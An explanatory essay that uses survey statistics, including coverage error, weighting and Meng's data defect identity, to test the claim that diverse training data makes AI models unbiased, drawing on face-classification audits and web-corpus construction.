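# Does more diverse training data make AI models unbiased? What survey statistics says

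## The claim, the terms and the argument behind it

Machine-learning models learn their behaviour from data, much of which comes from people, including their writing, photographs of them, their medical records and their opinions about which of two answers is better. Many people who build, buy or regulate these models believe that diverse enough training data will make a model unbiased. Survey statistics, the study of how to draw conclusions about a population from a sample of people, has dealt with a closely related problem since the 1940s. Survey statisticians ask separately who can enter a sample, whether the sample matches a stated population, which errors weighting can correct, and whether the recorded answers are true.

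The claim usually sounds like common sense. In an interview for UN Women's *How AI reinforces gender bias* (2025), the responsible-AI specialist Zinnya del Villar calls it "crucial" for training data to be diverse and to cover people of every gender, race and community. Data2X's *Gender Data and Equitable AI* (2025) links bias against women and girls in AI tools to their under-representation across the AI lifecycle. The Australian Government's *Statement 19*, part of a standard for public agencies, requires them to measure how well a dataset represents "the true population relevant to the purpose of the AI system". A help page from the health-care AI company Corti, *Our AI models are trained to avoid data biases*, promises "diverse" collection and "representative" sampling that ensures "balanced" datasets, as though these three different properties were interchangeable. Data are diverse if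 they contain many kinds of people or cases, in whatever proportions. They are balanced, in the simplest sense, if the listed groups appear in equal numbers. They can be representative only of a named population and for a named quantity, and they must be able to support accurate estimates of that quantity in that population.

Few people say outright that diverse data is enough to make a model unbiased. Del Villar lists it as the first of five steps, before transparent algorithms, diverse development teams, ethical frameworks and gender-responsive policy, and she also wants historical stereotypes removed from the data. The claim that diverse data is enough is mostly assumed rather than stated, which makes it hard to test until someone writes it out as an argument.

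### Four things called bias

To a statistician, bias is the systematic error of an estimate. The textbook account in Bit by Bit's *The total survey error framework* asks the reader to imagine running the same survey 1,000 times. The bias is the gap between the average of the 1,000 estimates and the true value; the variance is how widely the estimates scatter. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Position*, give the example of a survey on health insurance whose authors hand out the invitations in doctors' waiting rooms. People in waiting rooms are likelier than others to be insured, so the survey will overstate insurance coverage however often anyone repeats it. The two kinds of error combine in a simple way:

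expected squared error = bias² + variance

A procedure with a bias of one percentage point and a standard deviation of two points has an expected squared error of 1 + 4 = 5. An unbiased procedure with a standard deviation of four points has an expected squared error of 16. Statisticians therefore sometimes accept a little bias, and they use the word "bias" without moral judgment.

In discussions of AI, "bias" more often means a performance gap, where the model is less accurate for one group than for another. UN Women's examples include image-recognition systems that have trouble identifying women, particularly women of colour. *Fares on Fairness* (Schenk, Kern and Buskirk, 2025) calls a model fair if it works equally well for all parts of the population, which means it has no performance gap.

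A model has association bias when it links a group to a trait or role. Language models have often linked "nurse" to women and "scientist" to men. UN Geneva's *AI is getting women wrong as gender bias persists, data reveals* (2026) describes the same pattern in current systems, which link women to home and childcare and men to business and leadership. The article attributes this to "decades of unequal representation" in the training material. "Representation" can refer to how writers portray women as well as how many women appear. In the same article, Jayathma Wickramanayake of UN Women explains that the texts associated women with home and family, which concerns their portrayal and leaves open how many appear.

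Output skew occurs when a model's outputs favour some groups or opinions without supporting evidence in the input. For example, Amazon's recruitment tool, which the company dropped in 2018, favoured men's résumés.

A model can have one of these faults without the others. Suppose a hiring model assesses 100 men and 100 women, half of each group qualified, and makes ten mistakes in each group. It is 90 percent accurate for both, so there is no performance gap. But if it makes all ten mistakes among the men by accepting unqualified applicants, and all ten among the women by rejecting qualified ones, it passes 60 men and 40 women. UN Geneva also cites a study of 133 AI systems in which 44 percent showed gender bias. A reader cannot tell from that percentage alone which of the four faults the systems had, or whether the same change to the data would help all of them.

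### How a model learns from data

In the most common setting, supervised learning, developers start with examples, each paired with a label. An example might be a photograph of a skin lesion and its label a diagnosis. The model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, that turns an example into a prediction. Training adjusts the parameters so that the predictions come closer to the labels, and the training objective is the quantity that defines "closer". Usually it is an average over the n training examples:

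objective = (1/n) × the sum over all examples of loss(prediction, label)

The loss is a penalty that grows as the prediction gets further from the label. Each example contributes one term to the average, so a group that supplies 5 percent of the examples supplies 5 percent of the terms. The share of a training set that comes from each group is its allocation. Developers can also multiply an example's term by a weight to make it count for more or less.

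Large language models are trained in two stages. In pretraining, the model processes an enormous body of text and learns to "predict the next most likely word", in the words of the UK Government's AI playbook. The next word in the text serves as the label, so nobody has to supply one. In post-training, developers adjust the model towards answers that people prefer. They may pay people to write good answers, or to compare several answers and pick the best. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns these comparisons into a reward score and trains the model to raise it.

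A language model's training data comes from two groups, the people who wrote the text and the people who judged the answers, and diversity in one group does not make the other diverse. Eckman and colleagues point out that 22 percent of the workers who labelled data for InstructGPT, a language model OpenAI described in 2022, were Filipino and another 22 percent were Bangladeshi.

### How a survey makes an estimate

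A survey begins with a target population, which Ripberger's *Total Survey Error (TSE) and Total Survey Quality (TSQ)* defines as all the units to which one wants to generalise the results. If researchers want to know what share of adults in the United States have no health insurance, the target population is all adults in the United States. Nobody has a perfect list of them, so the researchers use a sampling frame, the list or source from which they can draw people, such as a telephone directory. For a body of web text, the frame is the set of pages that a crawler fetched and that survived filtering. The researchers draw a sample from the frame, and the people in the sample who answer are the respondents. An estimator is the rule that turns their answers into a figure for the population, in the simplest case the proportion of respondents who say they are uninsured.

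Errors can enter at every step, and survey researchers classify them in a scheme called total survey error. Its representation branch concerns who is in the data, and its measurement branch concerns what the data record about them. *TED-On* (Sen, Flöck and colleagues, 2019) sets out seven kinds of error under the two branches, following the standard textbook by Robert Groves and colleagues. The table lists each kind with an example from training data.

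| Error | In a survey | In training data |
|---|---|---|
| *Representation* | | |
| Coverage | The frame omits part of the target population | Some communities' writing never reaches a page that the crawler fetches |
| Sampling | The people drawn differ from the frame, by chance or because the design favours some of them | The examples chosen for training differ from those on hand |
| Nonresponse | People who refuse differ from people who answer | People who turn down labelling work differ from people who take it |
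| Adjustment | Reweighting after the survey introduces error of its own | Weights leave out the traits that shape how labellers judge |
| *Measurement* | | |
| Validity | The question captures a different concept from the intended one | Cost of care stands in for illness |
| Measurement | A respondent misunderstands, forgets or shades the truth | A labeller misreads a post or hurries |
| Processing | Staff miscode or mistype an answer | A cleaning script garbles a record |

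Missing data is usually a representation problem when a person is absent altogether, and mostly a measurement problem when the person is included but one entry in their record is blank, according to Gruber and colleagues (2023) in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*. Where no true answer exists, as with opinions, the paper defines error as the departure from what the researchers intended to capture.

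*Bit by Bit* notes that a survey gives bad estimates if either its sample is bad or its questions are badly worded, even when the other is perfect. Similarly, in machine learning, Legast, Calders and Fouss (2025) found in *No evaluation without fair representation* that how well methods for reducing bias work depends on the type of bias present. They studied selection bias, which comes from who enters the data, and label bias, which comes from the recorded answers.

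### From surveys to training data

A training set has much in common with a survey. In *Leveraging Machine Learning for Official Statistics*, Puts, Salgado and Daas (2024) treat the training set as a sample, the labels as imperfect measurements, and the trained parameters as estimates. They object to data scientists' habit of calling the training set the "ground truth", since both the labels and the recorded features of each case can contain errors.

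Eckman and colleagues focus on the people who label data. They argue that a labelling task is much like a web survey, with a prompt and a set of answers to choose from, and that in both, the answers should capture what each person really thinks and the people answering should reflect the judgments of the relevant population. Labels suffer from selection bias when people's willingness to take the job is correlated with their tendency to give a particular answer. Eckman and colleagues give the example of a keen cyclist, annoyed by cars in the bike lane, who is more likely to volunteer to label photographs of parking violations and also more likely to see a violation where others see none.

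Some experiments support the comparison. For the representation branch, Eckman and colleagues cite two studies that trained models on labels from different groups, women and men in one comparison and Asian and white labellers in another. The models made different predictions. For the measurement branch, they cite a 2023 study by Christoph Kern and colleagues, in which people marked tweets for hate speech and offensive language. The researchers randomly assigned labellers to answer both questions on one screen or on two, so the two groups of labellers should have been similar. Labellers with two screens flagged more tweets, and models trained on their labels performed better on several metrics.

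Schenk and colleagues apply the scheme to fairness. They use total survey error and Total Data Quality, which generalises it to other kinds of data, to trace a model's unequal performance back to errors of representation and measurement in its training data. Their paper is conceptual and offers developers a way to look for sources of unfairness early, before a finished model turns out to be accurate overall but worse for some groups.

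The fit is imperfect, as the people who propose it acknowledge. A survey describes an existing population, whereas a model has to predict cases that nobody has seen yet. Puts and colleagues explain the difference with the statistician W. Edwards Deming's example of a machine that makes bolts and a packer who boxes them by the hundred. Opening a box and counting shows how many of its bolts are defective, but not how many defective bolts the machine produces on average, because even the whole box is only a sample of the machine's output. Official statistics are mostly like the count of the box, while a model's predictions are like estimates of what the machine will produce, so even a complete record of today's population would leave room for error.

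Puts and colleagues also add a source of error that is not among the seven in the table, the assumptions built into the model. These assumptions cover which features the developers include, how they encode them, and what forms of relationship between features and labels the model can express.

The word "population" is also ambiguous. Eckman and colleagues acknowledge that they do not address whether it means the people who use a model or the people its use affects. In conference slides a year later, Eckman (2025) still listed which population to weight towards as a question needing more research. Without an answer, a call for data that "represent everyone" has no definite meaning.

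### The argument in six premises

With these terms in place, the reasoning from diverse data to an unbiased model can be written as six premises.

1. *Biased behaviour comes from people missing from the data.* The computer scientist Timnit Gebru gives a reason to take this seriously in Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* (2026), where she says that the internet "represents hegemonic views" and describes Wikipedia as "overwhelmingly Western and male".
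2. *Varied data represent the population served.* Once many kinds of people are in the data, on this view, the data will do as a stand-in for the people on whom the model will be used.
3. *Remaining imbalance can be weighted away.* Survey researchers do this routinely. Where more women than men respond, they weight the answers so that each sex counts in line with its share of the population.
4. *A model trained on representative data serves every group equally well.* Here the argument moves from the data to the model, and from accuracy for a population as a whole to accuracy for each group within it.
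5. *Labels record what we want predicted, equally well for everyone.* If the labels contain errors, those errors must not fall more heavily on some groups than on others.
6. *Training passes on the data's proportions and adds no bias of its own.* The model, on this premise, is a faithful summary of whatever its developers put in.

The conclusion depends on all six premises, and any one of them could be false while the other five hold, so each is tested separately below. Survey theory is very useful for assessing premises 1 to 3, which concern who is in the data, and premise 5, which concerns what the data record. It is less useful for premises 4 and 6, which concern what a model does with its data. Evidence on those two has to come mainly from experiments on trained models.

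## Coverage: who can enter the data at all

Premise 1 is that biased behaviour comes from people missing from the data. The clearest way to be missing is to be left out of the sampling frame, which causes coverage error. A survey that draws its sample from a telephone directory cannot reach anyone without a listed number, however many calls the interviewers make.

Nonresponse and thin representation can look much the same in the finished data. Nonresponse occurs when researchers invite someone in the frame who does not answer. Thin representation occurs when some members of a group enter the data, but too few for a reliable estimate or for a model to learn much about them. Researchers can send reminders to people who have not answered and collect more records of a thin group from the same source, but they need another source to reach people whom the frame leaves out.

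### How large the error is

Suppose the frame leaves out a share u of the target population. Let A be the average among the people it covers and B the average among the people it does not. The true average for everyone is

truth = (1 − u) × A + u × B

A survey confined to the frame estimates A, even if nothing else goes wrong. Its bias is therefore

bias = A − truth = A − (1 − u) × A − u × B = u × (A − B)

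Coverage bias equals the share of people left out times the difference between covered and uncovered people. Say a city asks residents whether they support a new bus route, but its list leaves out 20 percent of them. Support is 60 percent among people on the list and 40 percent among the rest. The survey's estimate is 60 percent, but the truth is 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 40 = 56 percent, so the bias is 0.2 × (60 − 40) = 4 percentage points.

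Sample size does not appear in the formula, so interviewing ten times as many people from the same list would still give 60 percent. The bias also depends on the question. If people on and off the list liked the bus route equally, leaving out a fifth of the city would not bias this estimate, though it might badly bias an estimate of income.

In practice, nobody has measured B. If a city official knows only that the list misses 20 percent of residents and that 60 percent of the rest support the route, true support could be anywhere from 48 percent (if no uncovered resident supports it) to 68 percent (if all of them do). Weighting cannot narrow that range without an assumption about the uncovered residents, because they have no records to weight.

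### The Literary Digest poll

The standard classroom example of a bad frame is the *Literary Digest* poll of the 1936 US presidential election. The magazine mailed postcard ballots to about 10 million people, taking most of the names from telephone directories and car registration lists. Nearly 2.4 million ballots came back, with 54 percent for the Republican, Alf Landon, and 41 percent for President Franklin D. Roosevelt, who won the election with 61 percent. The pollster George Gallup, whose own methods did better that year, blamed the list. During the Depression, people with telephones and cars were richer than most voters and so, he argued, more likely to vote Republican.

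That explanation is mostly wrong, according to Lusinchi (2012), in *“President” Landon and the 1936 Literary Digest Poll*. He reanalysed a May 1937 Gallup survey that asked people how they had voted, whether they had received a *Digest* ballot and whether they had returned it. After weighting the answers to match the *Digest*'s actual returns and response rate, he estimated that 56.6 percent of the people on the mailing list favoured Roosevelt, counting only the two main candidates. On the same basis, Roosevelt won 62.5 percent of the actual vote and 42.9 percent of the returned ballots. The list therefore accounts for 5.9 points of the 19.6-point error, and nonresponse for the other 13.7.

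The coverage formula also works for nonresponse, with people who did not answer in place of people off the list. About 76 percent of those who received a ballot did not return it. Lusinchi estimates that 60.9 percent of them favoured Roosevelt, compared with 42.9 percent of those who returned one, which gives a bias of 0.762 × (42.9 − 60.9) = −13.7 points. The list left out an even larger share, at least 78 percent of the 45.6 million voters, but this caused less bias because, on these figures, voters on and off the list differed by no more than about eight points in their support for Roosevelt.

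The 1937 survey is weak evidence because Gallup's interviewers filled quotas instead of choosing people at random, and 64 percent of those who remembered receiving a ballot claimed to have returned it, when the true rate was 24 percent. Peverill Squire, who analysed the same survey in 1988 without correcting for this, attributed about 11 points of the *Digest*'s error to its list and 7 to nonresponse. A better list would have removed most of the error by Squire's estimate, but less than a third by Lusinchi's. Both found that the *Digest* would have picked the right winner if everyone on its list had replied. A separate survey in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, also points to nonresponse, since Landon's supporters there were twice as likely as Roosevelt's to return their ballots.

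### Gender Shades and the case for diversity

The best-known evidence for premise 1 in AI comes from tests of software that labels faces as male or female. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) evaluated three commercial products, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. Existing test sets were poorly suited to comparing groups. In one released by the US government, 79.6 percent of the people had lighter skin and only 4.4 percent were women with darker skin. So the researchers built their own set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist assigned each face to one of six skin types, which the researchers grouped into "lighter" and "darker". Each combination of skin group and gender made up between 21 and 30 percent of the set.

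*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 on new versions that the three companies had released since the original audit. The table gives the original audit's error rates in percent and the gap in percentage points between each product's worst and best groups in both years.

| Product | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
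|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 33.8 | 3.6 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 | 34.4 | 16.7 |

Differences in photography between countries do not explain the original gaps. The South African portraits had consistent lighting and included both lighter- and darker-skinned people, yet Microsoft's product made mistakes only on darker-skinned women.

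Microsoft and Face++ closed most of their gaps in little more than a year, and IBM halved its own. Amazon and Kairos were not tested in the first audit. In 2018, Amazon misclassified 31.4 percent of darker-skinned women and Kairos 22.5 percent, while neither misclassified any lighter-skinned men. *Representation Matters* (Rolf, Worledge and colleagues, 2021) reports that companies responded to the first audit by collecting more data on the groups their products had served badly.

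The case for diverse data is strongest on coverage. A model cannot learn from faces that nobody collected, and collecting them need not make it worse for anyone else. The three audited products' overall error rates fell by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points, with no loss of accuracy for lighter-skinned men. In separate experiments, Rolf and colleagues found that the make-up of the training set affected accuracy more consistently than giving extra weight to under-represented groups did. A later section covers how much accuracy a group gains from each additional batch of data.

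The audits are limited evidence about coverage. The companies did not publish their training sets or say what else they had changed, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the improvement came from new data. The problem was also probably underrepresentation more than complete absence, since even the older test sets contained some darker-skinned women. True coverage error can arise earlier. Buolamwini and Gebru point out that many face datasets begin with a program that detects faces in a large collection of photographs, which leaves out any face the program misses. The 2018 re-audit similarly excluded any portrait in which a product found no face, so failing to detect a darker-skinned woman did not count against a product.

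Newer audits have mixed results. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face-recognition software on a different task, deciding whether two photographs show the same person. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, updated in March 2025, reports that the rate at which algorithms confuse two different people varies by age, sex or race. It attributes these errors mainly to similar facial anatomy and finds them even in pristine images. Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, reports that the disparities remained in September 2026, although the top-ranked algorithms had changed. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that disparities in age estimation were falling among the newest algorithms companies had submitted to NIST.

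*Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms* (2025) measured how well widely used face datasets cover combinations of age, race and gender, and traced much of the remaining disparity to the data. The remedy it tested narrowed the gaps, but it combined reweighting with two changes to the training method, so the result does not show the effect of better data alone.

### What gets into a web corpus

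Crawling and filtering set the frame of a web corpus. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues, 2026) describes both steps for the text collected to train GPT-NL, a Dutch language model funded by the Dutch government. One source is C5, a set of openly licensed pages from seven crawls by Common Crawl, which archives web pages and makes them freely available. C5 contains 149 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). English makes up 59 percent of them, Spanish 15 percent, and French, Italian and German about 8 percent each. Dutch makes up 1.9 percent, Afrikaans 0.2 percent and Frisian 0.1 percent. These shares describe openly licensed pages in eight chosen languages, not the whole web, and C5 contains nothing that speakers of other languages wrote in those languages.

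The GPT-NL team then excluded most of the Dutch text in C5 from its corpus. To be certain about licences, it checked websites by hand, but only those with more than 250,000 words, so smaller websites were left out whatever their licence or contents. About 37 million words remained from 2.8 billion Dutch tokens.

Quality filters can remove some people's writing more often than others'. The GPT-NL team runs a program that scores how Dutch each text is, and van Oort and colleagues warn that it may score dialects as "less Dutch", so that they are discarded more often. For example, if 100 of 1,000 pages are in dialect, and a filter keeps 95 percent of the standard pages but only 60 percent of the dialect pages, then 855 standard pages and 60 dialect pages remain. The dialect share falls from 10 percent to 6.6 percent. A strict enough cutoff would remove every dialect page, and underrepresentation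 would become coverage error. The team inspects texts close to the cutoff and adjusts it for each dataset, but does not report how much dialect the filters remove.

The same team also narrowed its coverage on purpose, partly to reduce bias. Van Oort and colleagues accept premise 1 almost explicitly, writing that large corpora under-represent many demographic groups and that models reproduce the resulting bias in their output. Yet they left out Reddit and most of Common Crawl, partly for copyright reasons and partly because such sources may be full of discriminatory, offensive or outdated opinions. Of the 36.4 billion Dutch tokens that remain, 14.1 billion come from municipal council papers. Together with other government documents, parliamentary papers and court rulings, these make up about 63 percent of the Dutch text, while ordinary web pages make up 0.1 percent.

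Officials and politicians wrote most of the remaining text, and people chatting online wrote very little of it. The corpus still contains offensive material. It includes archive texts at least 100 years old, and the team says many of these are harmful but kept them for what they record of Dutch history and culture. The finished model also learns from about 25 billion more Dutch tokens licensed from news publishers and other partners, so its coverage is wider than that of the public corpus. The team hoped that careful selection would reduce bias, but it did not measure whether a model trained on the corpus was less biased than one trained on the corpus plus Reddit.

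Premise 1 doesn't account for the problem the team was trying to solve, which is that discriminatory posts on Reddit are a source of bias because the people who wrote them are in the data. Adding other people's writing would dilute those posts without removing them, and removing whole websites would also remove what everyone else wrote there.

### Writers and the people they write about

A text corpus covers two populations, the people who write and the people they write about, and a group can be common in one and absent from the other. For example, the GPT-NL corpus contains more than 750,000 Dutch court rulings from this century, written by judges about defendants and other parties. A group that often ends up in court is well covered as a subject of these rulings, but its members wrote hardly any of the text.

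Another part of the corpus consists of sentences that no human wrote. A script generated them from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and a language model rephrased them. For privacy, the team removed entries about individuals without a Wikipedia page, so the sentences describe only people prominent enough to have one.

The team added 6.2 billion tokens of YouTube transcripts to widen the range of authors. It started with transcripts of English and Spanish speech, left out any already available in Dutch, and machine-translated the rest. This made the corpus more diverse without improving its coverage of Dutch speakers.

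Which population matters depends on the kind of bias. If a model misreads a Dutch dialect, it needs text by people who write in that dialect, and articles about them in standard Dutch will not help much. If a model links women with housework, the cause is how writers portray women, and more pages by the same writers would probably strengthen the link. New authors might weaken it, though people can also repeat stereotypes about their own group. Counting how often a corpus mentions women does not measure how many women wrote it.

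### Covered groups in uncovered situations

A dataset can include a group's members and still leave out the situations in which the model will be used on them. The portraits in *Gender Shades* show cooperative people facing the camera, and Buolamwini and Gebru expected higher error rates on less controlled photographs. The narrower gaps of 2018 were therefore measured only on official portraits. Police often search with much worse pictures. In one case, a face-recognition system wrongly matched Robert Williams, a Black man, to a surveillance image, and police arrested him.

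Aslam, Alsayed and colleagues (2026), in *CIFA*, looked for failures of this kind in gender classifiers trained on FairFace, a collection of photographs balanced by race, gender and age. One classifier was 92.8 percent accurate overall but 83.4 percent accurate on low-quality images. Accuracy was 71.7 percent in the worst combination of personal traits and image conditions.

The 71.7 percent figure probably overstates the problem, because it is the lowest result among many small groups, and some small groups will have low results by chance. The result for low-quality images is based on far more photographs, but the training data may not account for all of that gap either. A blurred photograph contains less information, so it would be harder to classify however many blurred photographs were in the training data.

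Aslam and colleagues also altered the brightness of the training photographs and added blur and noise, so that the model was trained on each face in more conditions. On FairFace, this raised accuracy in the worst combination from 71.7 to 74.3 percent for the same classifier, and from 71.4 to 77.4 percent for a second classifier with a different design. On another dataset, UTKFace, it lowered the second classifier's worst result from 74.2 to 71.4 percent. They did not test the more expensive alternative, collecting new photographs taken in poor conditions.

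## Representative, diverse, balanced and large data compared

Training data can include every kind of person a model will serve and still be unbalanced or unrepresentative. Collecting more data in the same way may not help. In Premise 2, however, such varied data stand in for the population the model will serve.

### Meanings of "representative"

The statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller published four papers on the phrase "representative sampling" in 1979 and 1980, after collecting examples from news articles, government documents, scientific papers and statistical works. *Representativeness of Surveys and its Analysis* (Ochsner, 2021) summarises the six main meanings they found.

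1. *General acclaim.* The writer vouches for the data and offers no evidence.
2. *Absence of selective forces.* Nothing about people affected whether they entered the sample.
3. *Miniature.* The sample has the same make-up as the population on a smaller scale.
4. *Typical or ideal case.* One example stands for a whole group, as when a researcher picks one country to stand for Southern Europe.
5. *Coverage.* The sample contains at least one member of every relevant group, in whatever proportions.
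6. *A vague term to be made precise.* The writer uses "representative" as shorthand and then describes how the sampling worked.

"Coverage" in this list means diversity. Kruskal and Mosteller found more confusion in scientific writing than in newspapers, and still more in statistics. They accepted only the last meaning listed, and only for probability sampling, in which everyone in the population has a known chance of selection.

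Most people probably have the miniature in mind, but nobody can build a complete one. Ochsner repeats an example with eight traits: two sexes, four marital statuses, five family sizes, four regions, six types of city, five occupational classes, four levels of education and three of income. These make 57,600 possible combinations. A sample of 1,000 people would leave at least 56,600 of them empty, and matching the population on all eight traits would still not guarantee a match on a ninth.

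Statisticians got round this problem by using "representative" to describe how a sample is drawn rather than the sample itself. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (Chasalow and Levy, 2021) traces the older idea of an "approximate miniature" to the Norwegian statistician Anders Kiaer in the 1890s. Jerzy Neyman applied the word to a method of sampling in 1934. For him, a sample can deliberately over-represent some groups, as long as the researchers know each person's chance of selection and allow for it in their estimates.

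Ochsner treats representativeness as a property of an estimate, so the same dataset can be biased for one research question but not for another. For example, the health-insurance survey handed out in doctors' waiting rooms might still estimate the share of left-handed people quite well, because handedness has little to do with visiting a doctor.

### How machine-learning researchers use the word

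*Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) reviewed 140 papers that introduced new datasets at two leading AI conferences in 2021. It recorded which meanings of "representative" each paper relied on, and a paper could rely on several. Coverage appeared in 93 papers, or 66 percent, and the miniature in only 25. Selective forces were mentioned in 48, mostly to admit that the data had them. Twelve papers made a bare claim, and one of these described passages from Wikipedia as "representative of all the possible temporal-sensitive information".

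When AI researchers describe their data as representative, they often mean that it is diverse. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard think that a popular documentation template, *Datasheets for Datasets*, may have encouraged this. It asks whether a sample is representative of a larger set and gives "geographic coverage" as its example.

Chasalow and Levy found a sharper conflict in the phrase "representation bias". Some researchers use it for a sample whose proportions differ from the population's. Others use it for a sample with too few records from a small group for a model to learn from, even if the proportions are right. If a group makes up 1 percent of both the population and the data, its representation is unbiased by the first definition but could be very biased by the second. Joy Buolamwini and Deborah Raji, who ran the second audit of face-classification products, use "user-representative" for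 a dataset with equal numbers from each subgroup of users. Such a dataset is not a miniature of the user population when the subgroups differ in size.

"Representative" has another use in data summarisation, where an algorithm picks a "representative set" of examples to stand for a larger dataset. If the larger dataset is skewed, a faithful summary will be skewed too. Chasalow and Levy conclude that the word usually needs qualifying and that writers should use it sparingly.

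### Three samples of 1,000 records

How well each kind of data works depends on the question, as an invented example shows. A city wants to know what share of its adults have used a new online clinic. One percent of them speak a minority language. The true rates of use are 60 percent among these speakers and 30 percent among everyone else, so the rate for all adults is 0.01 × 60 + 0.99 × 30 = 30.3 percent. The city can afford 1,000 records, all accurate.

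A proportional sample has 990 majority-language speakers and 10 minority-language speakers, drawn at random within each group. Its estimate for the whole city has a margin of error of 2.8 points, so 95 percent of such samples would give a figure within 2.8 points of the true one. For the minority, the margin is about 30 points, so the estimate could easily be anywhere from 30 to 90 percent.

An equal sample has 500 people from each group, again drawn at random. The margin for the minority falls to 4.3 points, but the plain average of all 1,000 records is about 45 percent, nearly 15 points too high for the whole city. The city can correct this by weighting the two groups at 99 and 1 percent, because it knows their true shares. The margin for the citywide figure is then 4 points, about the same as for a random sample half the size. This loss of precision is an example of a design effect, an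 important concept in the theory of survey weights.

A merely diverse sample might consist of 900 majority and 100 minority speakers who answered an online advertisement. Suppose clinic users are twice as likely to answer as non-users. Among the volunteers, 46 percent of the majority and 75 percent of the minority will have used the clinic. Weighting the groups to their true shares gives a citywide figure of 46 percent, still 16 points too high, because clinic users are overrepresented within each group.

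| Question | Proportional (990 + 10) | Equal (500 + 500) | Merely diverse (900 + 100 volunteers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What share of all adults have used the clinic? | Answers it, ±2.8 points | Answers it after weighting, ±4.0 points | Fails, 16 points too high even after weighting |
| What share of minority speakers have used it? | Fails, ±30 points | Answers it, ±4.3 points | Fails, 15 points too high |
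| How far apart are the two groups? | Fails, ±31 points | Answers it, ±5.9 points | About right, but only by luck |
| Has any minority speaker used it? | Answers it | Answers it | Answers it |

A diverse dataset can be enough to show that something exists, or to refute a claim that it never happens, so it is useful for finding faults. If the clinic's website rejects one minority speaker's name, that proves there is a fault, however that person came to be in the data, but it does not show how common the fault is.

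"Balanced" can also mean that each label is equally common in every group. For example, the city could choose 225 clinic users and 275 non-users from each language group, so that 45 percent of each group had used the clinic. Language and clinic use would then be statistically independent in the sample. Developers sometimes balance data this way so that a model cannot use a person's group to predict the label. But the city could not use this sample to measure how clinic use differs between the groups, because it would have set that difference to zero.

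Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard found a similar trade-off in trained models. They predicted the incomes of working Californians from census records, using three samples of 31,306 people. The first was proportional by age, sex and race. The second gave people a higher chance of selection the less they resembled others in the data, and the third used an algorithm that favours sets of records that differ from one another. When tested on other Californians, the proportional sample gave the lowest average squared error on a logarithmic scale of income, 0.792, against 0.832 for the second sample and 0.799 for the third. The proportional sample did almost exactly as well as the full training set, which was five times the size.

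The second sample did better by other standards. It gave lower errors than the proportional sample in 41 of 50 other places (49 states and Puerto Rico), and its errors were 4 percent lower on average across all 50. Among people with the same actual income, it also made predictions depend less on whether a person was White or Native American. The score for this dependence fell from 0.0017 to 0.0010, where zero means no dependence. Native Americans made up 0.9 percent of the California data.

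These results give some support to diverse data, particularly for a model that will be used on a new population, but they don't show that more diversity is always better. The third sample was the most diverse on both of the paper's measures, yet its score for dependence on race was 0.0015, barely better than the proportional sample's. The scores also don't measure how accurate the model was for Native Americans, and they come from a single task with a simple linear model.

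### How a tiny correlation spoils a large dataset

With enough records, even a proportional sample includes many from every group, and random errors shrink towards zero. In *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, Meng (2018) worked out how much a dataset's size reduces error when the records do not come from random sampling.

Take a population of N people, of whom n are in the data. Let G be the quantity of interest, say 1 for a vaccinated adult and 0 for an unvaccinated one. Let R be 1 for everyone in the data and 0 for everyone else. The average of G in the data equals the population average of R × G divided by the population average of R, which is n/N. Subtracting the true average of G leaves

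error = covariance of R and G ÷ (n/N)

A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, here those of R and G. With f standing for n/N, the standard deviation of R is √(f × (1 − f)). Putting this into the formula and simplifying gives Meng's identity:

error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

The first factor, ρ, is called the data defect correlation. It is the correlation, across the whole population, between being in the data and the quantity measured. It is positive if people with high values are more likely to be in the data and negative if they are less likely. Random sampling keeps it very close to zero, typically around 1/√N.

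The second factor depends on how many people are missing for each person included, and it is zero when the data contain everyone. Because it depends on the share of the population in the data, a million records from a small country give a smaller error than a million from a large one if ρ is the same.

The third factor, σ, is the standard deviation of G, which measures how much people differ in G. If everyone had the same value, a single record would give the right answer. For a yes-or-no quantity, σ is at most 0.5, when the population splits evenly.

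Now take the 255 million adults in the United States and a survey with 250,000 responses. Suppose ρ is 0.008 and σ is 0.5. Then (N − n)/n is 1,019 and its square root is 31.9, so

error = 0.008 × 31.9 × 0.5 = 0.128, or about 13 percentage points

A random sample of m people has an expected squared error of about σ²/m. With σ² = 0.25, this equals 0.128² when m is about 15. The quarter of a million responses therefore give an estimate about as accurate as one from 15 people chosen at random.

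A correlation as small as 0.008 can reflect a large relative difference in response rates, though Meng reports that audiences often find such results too extreme to believe. If half of all adults are vaccinated, an error of 13 points means that about 12 in every 10,000 vaccinated people answered the survey, compared with 7 in every 10,000 unvaccinated people. Vaccinated people were therefore 1.7 times as likely to answer. The correlation is small only because almost nobody in either group answered. Even if every respondent were vaccinated, it could not exceed 0.031.

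A larger sample reduces the error only if the extra records come from people the original method tended to miss, or if the data approach a complete census. Readers can also misread the identity as a guarantee that more data will help. If n rose to 2.5 million and ρ stayed at 0.008, the error would fall to 4 points. But if the survey grew by recruiting in the same way, with vaccinated people still 1.7 times as likely to answer, ρ would rise to 0.025 and the error would stay at about 13 points. This agrees with the formula for coverage bias, which does not include sample size.

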